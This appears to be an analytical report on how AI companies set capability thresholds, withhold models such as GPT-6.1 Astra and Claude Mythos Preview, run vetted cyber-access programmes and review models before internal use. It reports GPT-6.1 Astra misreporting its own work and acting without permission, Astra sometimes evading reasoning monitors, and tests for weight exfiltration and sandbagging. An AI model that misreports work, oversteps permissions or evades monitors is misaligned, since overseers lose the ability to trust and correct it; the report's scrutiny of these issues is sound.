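Anthropic has also revised its threshold for automated research twice since February 2026, when it reported that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that a model had crossed the previous version. A model now crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI appears to have doubled the rate of progress, fitting two years of progress into one. For example, if computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, effective computing power grows ninefold (3 × 3). At double the rate, it would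 grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year.

In July, Anthropic specified that an acceleration doesn't count if something else cancels it out. If progress from other sources slowed sharply and AI exactly made up the difference, growth would stay at ninefold a year and the doubling test would not be met, even if AI were doing most of the research. Anthropic says it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and argues that a steady trend is not a sign of it. That goal is reasonable, but the test would miss a company that had become dependent on AI for its research while the growth rate stayed the same.

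Companies have good reasons to revise thresholds, because they wrote the early ones with little evidence. In 2024 Anthropic downgraded its threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive on their own, because it decided that the level it had chosen didn't warrant stronger protection. Some changes make a policy stricter. Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in the same update, and OpenAI made self-improvement a separate category in 2025.

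The baseline a company measures against can matter as much as the wording of its rule. OpenAI measures help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's test for novel weapons assumes a team that otherwise has only the best AI of 2023. Because these dates are fixed, the thresholds don't rise as everyone's models improve. Meta's "uniquely enable" standard may be easier to escape once competitors' models can do the same thing. If a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI's rules let it relax its own requirements, provided that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, that it announces the change, and that it stays more protective than the competitor.

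### Can a company comply by simply not releasing?

If a rule applies only to release, a company can comply by using the model only internally. This prevents misuse by customers, but not misuse by employees, theft of the weights or harmful actions by the model itself. OpenAI's requirements for models at its High level for biology apply only to release, except for the security controls.

A promise to halt development covers more than a promise not to release a model, since it applies whether or not the company plans a release. According to METR, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had at least some commitment of this kind at the end of 2025, and xAI had none. But such a promise can still leave a gap, because a company could stop training a model and let its staff keep using the existing version. OpenAI's August controls for Astra avoided this by covering the model's use as well as its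 training.

In February, Anthropic rewrote its rules, replacing one about storing models with a duty to report on some of them. A Risk Report must cover an internal model if its risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those of models in earlier reports. Any model that does large-scale research entirely by itself meets this threshold. Anthropic must also publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of this kind than any model it has publicly analysed, but it can keep using the model in the meantime. Neither duty applies to an internal model if the only danger is that people could use it to make a biological weapon.

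OpenAI has gone furthest towards closing the gap. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a risk is acceptably low. Raj (2026) reported in *Stopped in 35 secs* that by November, every research job at OpenAI in which a model acts as an agent had to be linked to an approved safety case. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before it goes to customers. Under this system, a model that fails the first review should not reach OpenAI's staff for everyday work.

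OpenAI still reviews its own work, and says only that the Safety Advisory Group "may" look at the results. It has promised to bring the August safeguards into the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document it wrote to meet its legal obligations, covers internal models only "in some cases", and then only for the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

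One of Anthropic's recommendations for the industry is stricter than any of these. It says that once AI can automate AI research, developers should use internal controls to keep even their own chief executive from getting around the rules on how staff may use a model. Anthropic has not committed to following this recommendation alone.

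## Which models have been held back, and what ended the restriction?

Five cases are documented well enough to compare. OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019, and in 2026 it delayed GPT-6 Astra and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners and kept a more capable model, known only as Model 2, for its own staff. Only the delay to GPT-6 Astra clearly followed from a published capability threshold. The companies made the other four decisions on their own judgement, for reasons ranging from concern about fake news to a model misreporting its own work.

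### GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write convincing fake news. It withheld the full 1.5-billion-parameter version, citing possible misuse. Some AI researchers thought this was a wise precaution and others dismissed it as a publicity stunt, according to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*. In May, OpenAI switched to what it called a staged release, publishing larger and larger versions until the full model came out in November. By then, the harms OpenAI feared had not appeared, and similar models were already available elsewhere.

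That outcome fits the critics' view that GPT-2 was never very dangerous. It also fits OpenAI's approach, since the point of a staged release is to see what people do with a small version before publishing a large one. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, thought other teams could easily reproduce the work, so the staged release wasn't particularly useful in this case, though it might set a precedent. OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, described the staged release as a prototype for responsible norms.

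Most developers of language models tested a model, trained it to refuse harmful requests, and released it, rather than following the precedent. One likely reason is that release had become easier to reverse. OpenAI had published GPT-2's weights, but it offered GPT-3 through a programming interface, so after launch it could still fix problems it had missed. Meta, however, published the weights of its LLaMA models.

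Google described its image generator Imagen in 2022 without releasing it, and Meta did the same in 2023 with Voicebox, which generates speech. Both companies cited possible misuse.

Clark left OpenAI in December 2020 and helped to found Anthropic, which made the next prominent decision of this kind.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Early in training, Anthropic saw signs that Mythos Preview would be very capable, and it worried that the model might damage the company's own systems. Before giving staff wide access, it spent 24 hours reviewing the model's alignment, which it had never done before an internal launch. Staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026. Fortune revealed the model's existence in March after a data leak (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would not make the model generally available.

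In the model's system card, Anthropic attributed its decision to restrict access largely to hacking. The model could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers and exploit them without human help, and broad access could speed up attackers as well as defenders. News reports often describe the reason more broadly, saying that Anthropic found the model too dangerous to release. Anthropic judged that the risk of catastrophe from novel chemical and biological weapons would stay low even after a general release, though with substantial uncertainty. According to a footnote, the company's scaling policy did not require the restriction.

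Mythos Preview's biggest advance over Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, was in turning flaws into working attacks. On a set of flaws in Firefox 147, Opus 4.6 produced two working attacks in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181, as The Decoder reports. In another test, on about a thousand open-source projects, Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully patched programs, and Opus 4.6 did so once. The gap was much smaller on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws, with Mythos Preview scoring 83.1% and Opus 4.6 scoring 66.6%.

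Mythos Preview also found old flaws that people and automated tools had missed:

- A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine just by connecting to it.
- A 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a heavily tested media library, was in a line of code that an automated tool had run five million times without noticing the problem.
- In FreeBSD, another operating system, the model found a 17-year-old flaw and wrote a working attack for it.

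Anthropic put the total at thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser.

Anthropic's staff continued to use the model. Anthropic also gave it to external testers, including government bodies, and, through Project Glasswing, to organisations that maintain important software. Those organisations could use it only for cybersecurity.

Anthropic always meant the restriction on Mythos-class models to be temporary. It planned to test and refine new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model, then release Mythos-class models widely. When it launched Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May, it reported "swift progress" on the safeguards and said it planned a wide release within weeks, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026). Claude Fable 5 became generally available on 9 June, nine weeks after the April announcement.

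Anthropic says it ended the restriction because it was confident in its safeguards. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product management at the company, told Fortune that this was very much why it released Fable 5 when it did. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. Outside tests gave the company some reason to change its mind, although the UK AI Security Institute had not finished its own tests when Fable 5 launched. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), concedes that releasing such a capable model carries risks.

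The restriction did not end for hacking. *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reported that the public version blocks cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic had replaced a restriction on the whole model with one on certain subjects, and general access now depended on how well its classifiers could recognise those subjects. Penn expected the classifiers to block some harmless requests at first. She said Anthropic wanted to release the model safely as soon as it could and would improve the safeguards after launch.

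### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI announced its concerns about Astra much sooner after forming them. On the night of 6 August 2026, after only a few days of evaluations, the company concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability. It published the warning the next day, while the model was still in development.

Later tests supported the warning. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, the benchmark of flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. OpenAI worried that Astra's training text might have included the answers, so it built a new version of the benchmark from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra produced working attacks on these far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, while generating much less text. During the test, it also found and used two previously unreported flaws, which OpenAI began disclosing to the software's maintainers.

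The delay affected OpenAI's own researchers as well as its customers. On 18 August OpenAI still had many paused jobs to move to more secure systems, and it was moving safety and alignment research first. It said securing its research systems had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

The Critical warning did not cause all of this lost time. The two-week training pause followed the Hugging Face incident, which did not involve Astra, and the large run that restarted on 28 August was for future versions of Astra, not the version that went on sale in September. It is therefore hard to say how much earlier Astra would have come out if OpenAI had rated it High instead of Critical.

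On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and, in the same post, judged that the safeguards were good enough for release. It launched the model two days later, 27 days after the first warning. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak programme would get it first, and that paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers would follow "in the coming days". Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compared this to Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos. Both companies started with a limited group, but OpenAI promised the wider release within days, while Anthropic had taken nine weeks.

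OpenAI also limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers at first, and later to vetted defenders. Both companies eventually sold their strongest models to the public but reserved the models' hacking abilities for people they had vetted.

OpenAI disclosed a weak point in its case for release. One of Astra's safeguards is a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning for signs of unauthorised actions. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra controls this reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI said that these results came mostly from tests that instructed the model to hide, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. Even so, OpenAI released its first Critical model with this safeguard less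 dependable than it had been for the previous model.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, less than four weeks after launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. The new version wrote better and could finish more difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal in an interview carried in Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* that it had become worse in two ways. It wasn't always honest about what it had or hadn't done. It also pushed ahead without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools and services when that could be unsafe.

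Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within the limits of its task and avoiding what OpenAI calls laziness, or giving up too easily. If a user asks a model to update a report and one of the files is locked, a lazy model stops, an overeager one looks for another way into the file, and a dishonest one leaves the file out and reports that the work is done. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models, but according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Jain said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on authorisation or on how it described its work to users.

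The safeguards that allowed Fable 5's release would not have solved this problem. A classifier that blocks hacking requests does little when the user asks for something ordinary and the model goes too far. Vetting customers wouldn't help much either, because an honest customer would face the same behaviour. OpenAI could add monitoring, as it did for GPT-6 Astra, but it has to change the model to remove the fault.

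News organisations disagreed about whether OpenAI had cancelled the model or postponed it. The Journal reported that OpenAI was scrapping the release, but *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) called it a delay. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* adds that OpenAI planned to investigate what had gone wrong and keep refining the underlying model, which might contribute to later versions of GPT-6. Some weeks later, in November, OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, instead of GPT-6.1. That month, it cited GPT-6.1 as an example of a model it holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

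Jain's statements describe the failures without giving scores, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short of the standard, or whether GPT-6 Astra would have passed the same tests comfortably or narrowly.

### Anthropic's Model 2

Anthropic disclosed Model 2 in a Risk Report on 14 August 2026. The company called it somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and a "noticeable improvement" for many internal tasks, but not as large an advance as the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. Staff use Model 2 heavily to write software and generate training data, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The article also mentions a Model 1, which is about as capable as Mythos 5 and which Anthropic does not expect to use widely even internally.

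The size of Model 2's lead depends on the measure. The blogger Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, cites a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, on which Model 2 scored 62.8%, Mythos Preview 54.8% and Mythos 5 50.3%. On a broader index of ability, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, which Zvi equates to about a month of progress. He suspects that the index understates the model's ability because Anthropic didn't give it the general skills a product would need. Anthropic also warned that its most concrete tests no longer detect improvements in its models, so it was less sure of its assessment than in earlier reports.

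Anthropic said it had no current plans to release Model 2. It told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release, and that Model 2 is one of these (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*). Some accounts described this as a safety decision. OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents, stated that Anthropic would not release Model 2 because of concerns about misalignment and cybersecurity. Anthropic did raise its estimate of misalignment risk to "low" in the Risk Report, but it did not give that as its reason for keeping Model 2 internal.

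Outsiders cannot verify this explanation, and it leaves open why Anthropic never intended to release the model. Zvi thinks the model may be too specialised for customers, but he also considers it plausible that Anthropic sees it as too dangerous or doesn't want to speed up its competitors. The test scores fit specialisation fairly well, since Model 2's clearest lead is in the kind of work Anthropic's own staff do, but they don't rule out the other two reasons.

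Model 2 has also been in use for longer than the public has known about it. The Risk Report describes the situation on 15 July, a month before it was published. The restriction has no foreseeable end, because Anthropic has not set any condition for releasing the model.

### Are these announcements marketing?

The suspicion people had about GPT-2 is reasonable for the 2026 models too, because a company that calls its model too capable to release also tells customers and investors that the model is very capable. Nolan notes that Anthropic launched Fable 5 just over a week after confidentially filing to go public. OpenAI gave its August warning about Astra to Axios first, and by September news coverage of a product launch included the Critical rating.

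Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview may have been good publicity, but they are better supported than OpenAI's were about GPT-2. In 2019, OpenAI had a model that wrote well and worried about what people might do with it. Anthropic could name specific flaws in specific programs, which the programs' maintainers could confirm or deny. But outsiders could not check the total of "thousands" of flaws or the 181 Firefox attacks this way when Anthropic announced them.

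Security specialists had independently noticed a similar change. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer, recalled that AI-generated security reports used to be obviously wrong or poor, until "the world switched". In late March, before the Mythos announcement, the security researcher Thomas Ptacek argued in a widely discussed essay that AI coding agents would transform the search for exploitable flaws. Both were talking about AI tools in general, so their accounts support the trend more than they support Anthropic's claims about one model. The UK AI Security Institute provided more direct evidence when it gave Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 similar hacking ratings. These ratings confirm that the ability was real and that Anthropic was not the only company to have it.

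The Astra evidence is similar. The maintainers of the affected software can check the previously unknown flaws OpenAI reported to them. The research delays are harder to verify, because OpenAI is the only source for what it paused and how much that set back its work. But if its account is accurate, OpenAI delayed its own research, which would be a lot to give up for attention.

The theory that companies hold models back as marketing fits GPT-6.1 Astra poorly. OpenAI told customers that its newest model was less honest about its work than the one they already had, a day before a developer conference where it had launched products in the past. The announcement may still have helped OpenAI's reputation, because the industry was under pressure to show restraint and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. The theory fits Model 2 worst of all. Anthropic could have encouraged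 the idea that the model was too dangerous to sell, but it described the model in a 186-page report and told a journalist that such models were routine.

Publicity therefore probably affected when and how the companies announced some of these decisions. But the test results explain the decisions about Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra better than publicity does. GPT-6.1 is harder to judge because OpenAI gave so little detail.

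### How the reasons differ

A company's reason for holding a model back determines what would have to change before release. If the company fears misuse, it can add classifiers and vet users without altering the model. If the model itself misbehaves, the company usually has to train it further or replace it. A model that was never meant to be a product may stay internal however safe it is.

Cost is another possible reason, though no company gave it in these five cases. Anthropic priced Mythos Preview at $25 per million input tokens (words or parts of words) and $125 per million output tokens for partners who had used up their free credits. Fable 5 launched at $10 and $50, still twice the price of Opus 4.8. If those prices reflect running costs, Mythos Preview would have been expensive to offer to everyone, and a model that was cheaper to run arrived at the same time as the safeguards. Anthropic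 said hacking was "largely" the reason for the restriction, so there may have been others. *Behold Mythos!* notes that Anthropic has not disclosed how large Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are. Outsiders therefore have little basis for estimating what they cost to run.

All five cases come from OpenAI and Anthropic. This is only weak evidence that Google, Meta and xAI have no comparable models in internal use, because a company can keep a model private without announcing that it exists.

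| Reason | Model | How long | What ended the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | GPT-2 | February to November 2019 | The feared harms had not appeared, and similar models were available |
| Misuse | Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April to 9 June 2026, when a model of the same class went on general release | New classifiers; hacking help remains restricted |
| Misuse and misalignment | GPT-6 Astra | 7 August to 3 September 2026 | Stronger refusals, monitoring and security; advanced hacking help remains restricted |
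| Misalignment | GPT-6.1 Astra | From 28 September 2026 | OpenAI released a successor instead |
| No intended product | Model 2 | Disclosed 14 August 2026 | Nothing so far; Anthropic announced no plan to release it |
| Cost | None of the five, by the companies' own accounts | – | – |

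## How do selected outsiders get access to a restricted model?

Anthropic decided in April 2026 not to sell Claude Mythos Preview to the public, but it gave about 50 organisations access through Project Glasswing so they could use the model on their own software. It expected attackers to get an equally good model before long, and defenders who started early could fix flaws before then. A developer that restricts access relies mainly on having picked trustworthy users, rather than on its safeguards to stop dangerous requests from anyone, as it would under a general release.

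### Joining Project Glasswing

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), names eleven outside partners. Seven are large technology companies (Apple, Microsoft, Google, Nvidia, Cisco, Broadcom and Amazon Web Services) and two are security firms (Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike). The bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, complete the list. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic chose them based on how much of the world depends on their code.

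Partners could use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Anthropic expected them to search source code, test finished programs without seeing the source, secure laptops and other devices, and do penetration testing, attacking a system with its owner's permission. It set aside up to $100 million in credits for this work. Once the credits ran out, partners would pay by the token. Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

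Anthropic's classifiers monitored the Glasswing partners' traffic but did not block it. Anthropic sorted possible misuse into three categories by how often the activity has a harmless purpose: almost never, as with developing computer worms; sometimes, as with writing exploits; and usually, as with searching for flaws. In publicly released models, the company planned to block the first category and most exploit writing. Glasswing partners needed to write exploits for the work Anthropic had admitted them to do, and they were few enough for Anthropic to vet each one. Because their traffic is not blocked, the model may answer a malicious request from a partner's account before anyone at Anthropic notices it.

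On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a major attack on most of the new partners could affect more than 100 million people. Each partner had to meet security requirements before getting access. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also got access. A few Indian organisations also joined, but Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026) could not name them.

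### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reports that by 22 May the original partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their software. ("Critical" here is the security industry's top severity rating, not OpenAI's Critical threshold.) Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. The update gave no total for flaws that partners had fixed.

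More is public about open-source software, which Anthropic scanned itself. By the May update, Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They confirmed 1,587 as real, but only 1,094 as high or critical. Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 high or critical flaws, and they had patched 75 of them.

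Anthropic offered three explanations for the low number of patches. Maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and many reports were recent. Some patches are released without an announcement, so Anthropic may miss them. Many maintainers are also overloaded, and some asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. A patch for a serious flaw took two weeks on average.

By 2 November, a public dashboard from Anthropic (2026) listed 37,966 possible flaws of every severity, found by all Claude models, not just Mythos Preview. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic had reported 5,087 to maintainers, 3,225 of them without an outside check, and maintainers had patched 629, or about 12% of those reported. In May, the share for high and critical flaws was about 14%. The two figures cover different severities, and new reports keep arriving, but the fixes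 had clearly not caught up. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the number of reported flaws fell between October and November because many were duplicates.

Outsiders have trouble reconciling these numbers. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the dashboard with Anthropic's detailed ledger in September. The dashboard counted 421 patched flaws and the ledger 202. Among flaws that maintainers also rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave only 51.3% such a rating. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data about software flaws. He does not dispute that AI tools find real flaws. The security expert Bruce Schneier was harsher about the May update, objecting in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost nothing had been patched and that the company was asking people to trust it. Anthropic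 withholds details until maintainers have had time to fix a flaw, since publishing them earlier would help attackers. Until then, it publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding so outsiders can later check that the company has not changed the record.

A weaker model led to fixes much faster when the people using it owned the code. Anthropic's business customers patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, which was already generally available. Access to the strongest model therefore helps an open-source project less if no one is free to write the patches.

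### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks. In April it added further levels for people who could prove that they were defenders, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. In May the scheme became part of Daybreak, OpenAI's suite of security products. Daybreak began mostly by loosening the safeguards on GPT-5.5, a model already on sale, whereas Glasswing began with a model that nobody outside the project could use. However, CyberScoop reported that a specialised version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was available only in a limited preview.

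Individuals who apply to OpenAI for access must be at least 18 and pass an identity check that includes government ID. Meeting these requirements does not guarantee approval, because OpenAI also weighs the applicant's intended use, the risk, and how much the applicant could contribute to cybersecurity more broadly. Companies and governments apply separately.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* says that approved users get one of two settings. Daybreak Blue loosens the safeguards on general models for defensive work, and Daybreak Red gives access to models OpenAI has trained specifically for security. In OpenAI's tests, Blue let Astra complete most of the defensive tasks that the default safeguards had blocked. According to SecurityBrief UK, OpenAI said that one Red model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, had found more than 400 flaws linked to gaining extra privileges in the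 kernel of a well-known operating system. OpenAI was still working with maintainers to fix them.

In June, OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits started Patch the Planet, which helps open-source projects turn findings into fixes. More than 30 projects, including Python and cURL, had signed up by then, according to ITPro's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cyber program*. In August, OpenAI expanded a partner programme that lets firms such as Accenture, IBM and Cloudflare use the models on their customers' behalf. *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders' Hands* (Mboizi, 2026) reports that in September the company committed $1 billion in subsidised access and support over six months, with priority for defenders short of resources.

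Anthropic moved towards a similar system on 6 October, when it opened three levels of access to applicants through its Cyber Verification Program. Glasswing members move to the highest level. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) bans some uses at every level, including extortion and the mass destruction of data.

| Level | Who can apply | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws |
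| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users each | Penetration testing, writing exploits |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users each | Attack tests on critical systems such as power grids |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Finding flaws, reviewing code, checking patches |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Individuals and organisations | Vulnerability research, confirming exploits, security testing |

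Although Google trains competing models, it was among the first Glasswing members. It also sells approved customers access to Mythos through its cloud service.

### Does the government choose the partners?

The US government takes part in some of these decisions. Anthropic consulted it before the June expansion of Glasswing, and now reviews every application for Specialized Access in depth "in collaboration with the US government". The lower two levels do not have this joint review. Anthropic does not say whether officials can veto an applicant.

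The government can also close access altogether. Its 12 June order against use by foreign nationals covered Mythos 5 as well as the public Fable 5, so it affected partners Anthropic had already vetted.

### What vetting can and cannot establish

A developer can check fairly well who an applicant is, who employs them, and what they say they will do with the model. Anthropic may ask an individual for a passport and a live selfie. An organisation that wants Red Team Access must show evidence of security work, such as an accreditation, a published flaw it discovered, or a redacted test report. Anthropic prefers records it can look up itself, because an applicant could fake a screenshot. But it relies on the organisation's word that many security controls are in place.

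These checks don't confirm who is using an approved account later, so someone who steals one gets its owner's access. Since 1 September, OpenAI has therefore required individual members to log in with a passkey stored on a physical device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Anthropic requires customers to replace their programs' access keys at least every seven days, and will stop accepting long-lived keys for Defense Access on 15 December.

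A dishonest employee is harder to stop, because the account, the device and the employer are all genuine. Anthropic requires background checks at its two higher levels, but these only show what a person has already been caught doing. Monitoring can catch misuse as it happens or afterwards. Anthropic normally keeps the data of everyone in its programme for this purpose, although organisations with an existing exemption for Fable or Mythos can avoid this.

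An honest applicant's purpose may also change. A security firm can take on a new client or get a new owner, and a government can order a company to hand over its access. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists compelled access among the grounds for refusal. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Program members need separate approval before using the model for clients. But existing Glasswing members do not need reapproval for current models, so a change since their first review could go unnoticed.

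OpenAI's *Enterprise trusted access for cyber* says its vetting checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse". OpenAI says its contract also makes most customers pay for third-party claims if someone misuses their credentials in breach of the terms. This gives a large company a strong reason to guard its accounts, but it does little to deter a thief or an employee who has nothing to lose.

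Each additional partner raises the risk that the wrong person will use the model. Suppose each partner has an independent 1% chance per year of letting this happen (an invented figure). The chance of at least one such failure in a year is about 40% with 50 partners and about 87% with 200. Contractors have already gained access to Mythos Preview without authorisation. Unauthorised access is less serious than theft of the weights because an intruder who is caught loses access, but the intruder keeps any working attack the model has produced.

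Developers can help more defenders without giving them all direct access to the model. Since August, scans in Claude Security have run on Mythos 5, but users receive only a list of flaws and suggested fixes. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access is the riskiest kind, because it lets a malicious user steer the model. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which partners use the model and give customers only the results. OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network* lists more than a dozen security companies building products or services this way. An accurate list of unfixed flaws would still help an attacker, so these products have to control whose code a customer can scan.

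### Who had to wait?

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described organisations lobbying Anthropic for two months to get Mythos Preview. Anthropic was still working on a formal access programme, so applicants had no published rules to meet. CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks sell security products and belong to both Anthropic's and OpenAI's access schemes, which may let them offer services that smaller rivals can't match. Anthropic and OpenAI could also make money from their most dangerous models while both were considering going public.

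Small open-source projects had some routes to access. The Linux Foundation was a launch partner, and individual maintainers could apply through a separate Anthropic programme. But many maintainers experienced the new models mainly as extra work. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of cURL, was spending hours a day on AI-assisted security reports before Glasswing began. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, quotes him saying that many of the reports were really good.

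Independent researchers still get less access than companies do. Anthropic offers individuals only Defense Access, so even a freelance researcher with a long record cannot get the settings for writing exploits that a company's in-house team can. A small testing firm can apply for them, but if it lacks an accreditation or similar proof, it must have been registered for at least a year and employ at least two testers with recognised certificates. The US government is involved in every review for the highest level of access, which is an obstacle for organisations outside the United States.

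Anthropic says it started with the software most people depend on and intends to widen access as its safeguards improve. It has said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools, compared with the roughly 200 in Glasswing in June. It has since added $35 million in credits for open-source security. Willison, an independent developer who was left out, thought at launch that giving trusted teams extra time was a reasonable trade-off.

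The argument is strongest for shared software. When Mozilla fixes Firefox, everyone who installs the update benefits, including people who would never have qualified for access. The argument is weaker for a hospital whose main problem is its own badly configured network, because a patch from Microsoft or Apple won't fix that. The hospital needs someone to examine its systems, and the subsidies and partner-run services that could help with this came months after the largest companies got the model.

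## What controls apply to a model used only inside the company?

Acharya and Delaney argue in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems* that the models companies use internally may be much more capable in fields such as hacking and biotechnology than any model on sale, which makes them a target for theft, misuse and sabotage. A company therefore needs controls on internal use even if it never plans to release the model, starting before most employees get access.

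### The review before internal use

This review takes place before a model has permissions that would let it damage the company's systems or research, and is meant to find out whether it is likely to do so. During its 24-hour review of Mythos Preview, Anthropic kept the model out of tools that would let it act inside the company, such as the coding agent Claude Code, while staff from several teams ran about a dozen quick checks. *Claude Mythos Preview*, an online summary of what Anthropic published, describes some of them. One tested whether the model might get its own weights out of the company. Another looked for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test to hide an ability. For a third, staff gave the model a week's worth of real requests made to internal coding agents and had monitors check what it did.

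The replay is probably the most informative of these, because it uses the kind of work the model is about to do and because a model is less likely to recognise real requests as a test.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August describes its review process for models used internally. By Zvi's account, the review is much shorter than the one before a public release and consists mostly of discussions among the people responsible. Nearly all the evidence comes from earlier versions of the model, so it is reliable only if later training changed little. Zvi is glad the review exists but argues that if internal use is the greatest danger, the main review should come before it. Anthropic's reason for the short review is practical, and Zvi accepts that testing every new version thoroughly would be expensive. His objection gets stronger, though, as companies give models more freedom internally.

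If only a planned release triggers the longer review, a model that stays internal, like Model 2, may never get that review. Some pre-release tests, such as checking how a model answers a teenager's question about self-harm, hardly matter for a model without customers. Tests for dangerous abilities and misalignment do matter, because staff use Model 2 heavily. Anthropic included Model 2 in its August assessment of misalignment. But *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that part of the assessment's argument is that Model 2 should behave like earlier models because Anthropic trained them in similar ways.

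OpenAI's review is stricter, at least as described, because an Astra model must pass an alignment evaluation before internal use. A fixed test is harder to argue around than a meeting. But OpenAI chose the test, and its short description of the internal controls does not specify what result would count as a failure.

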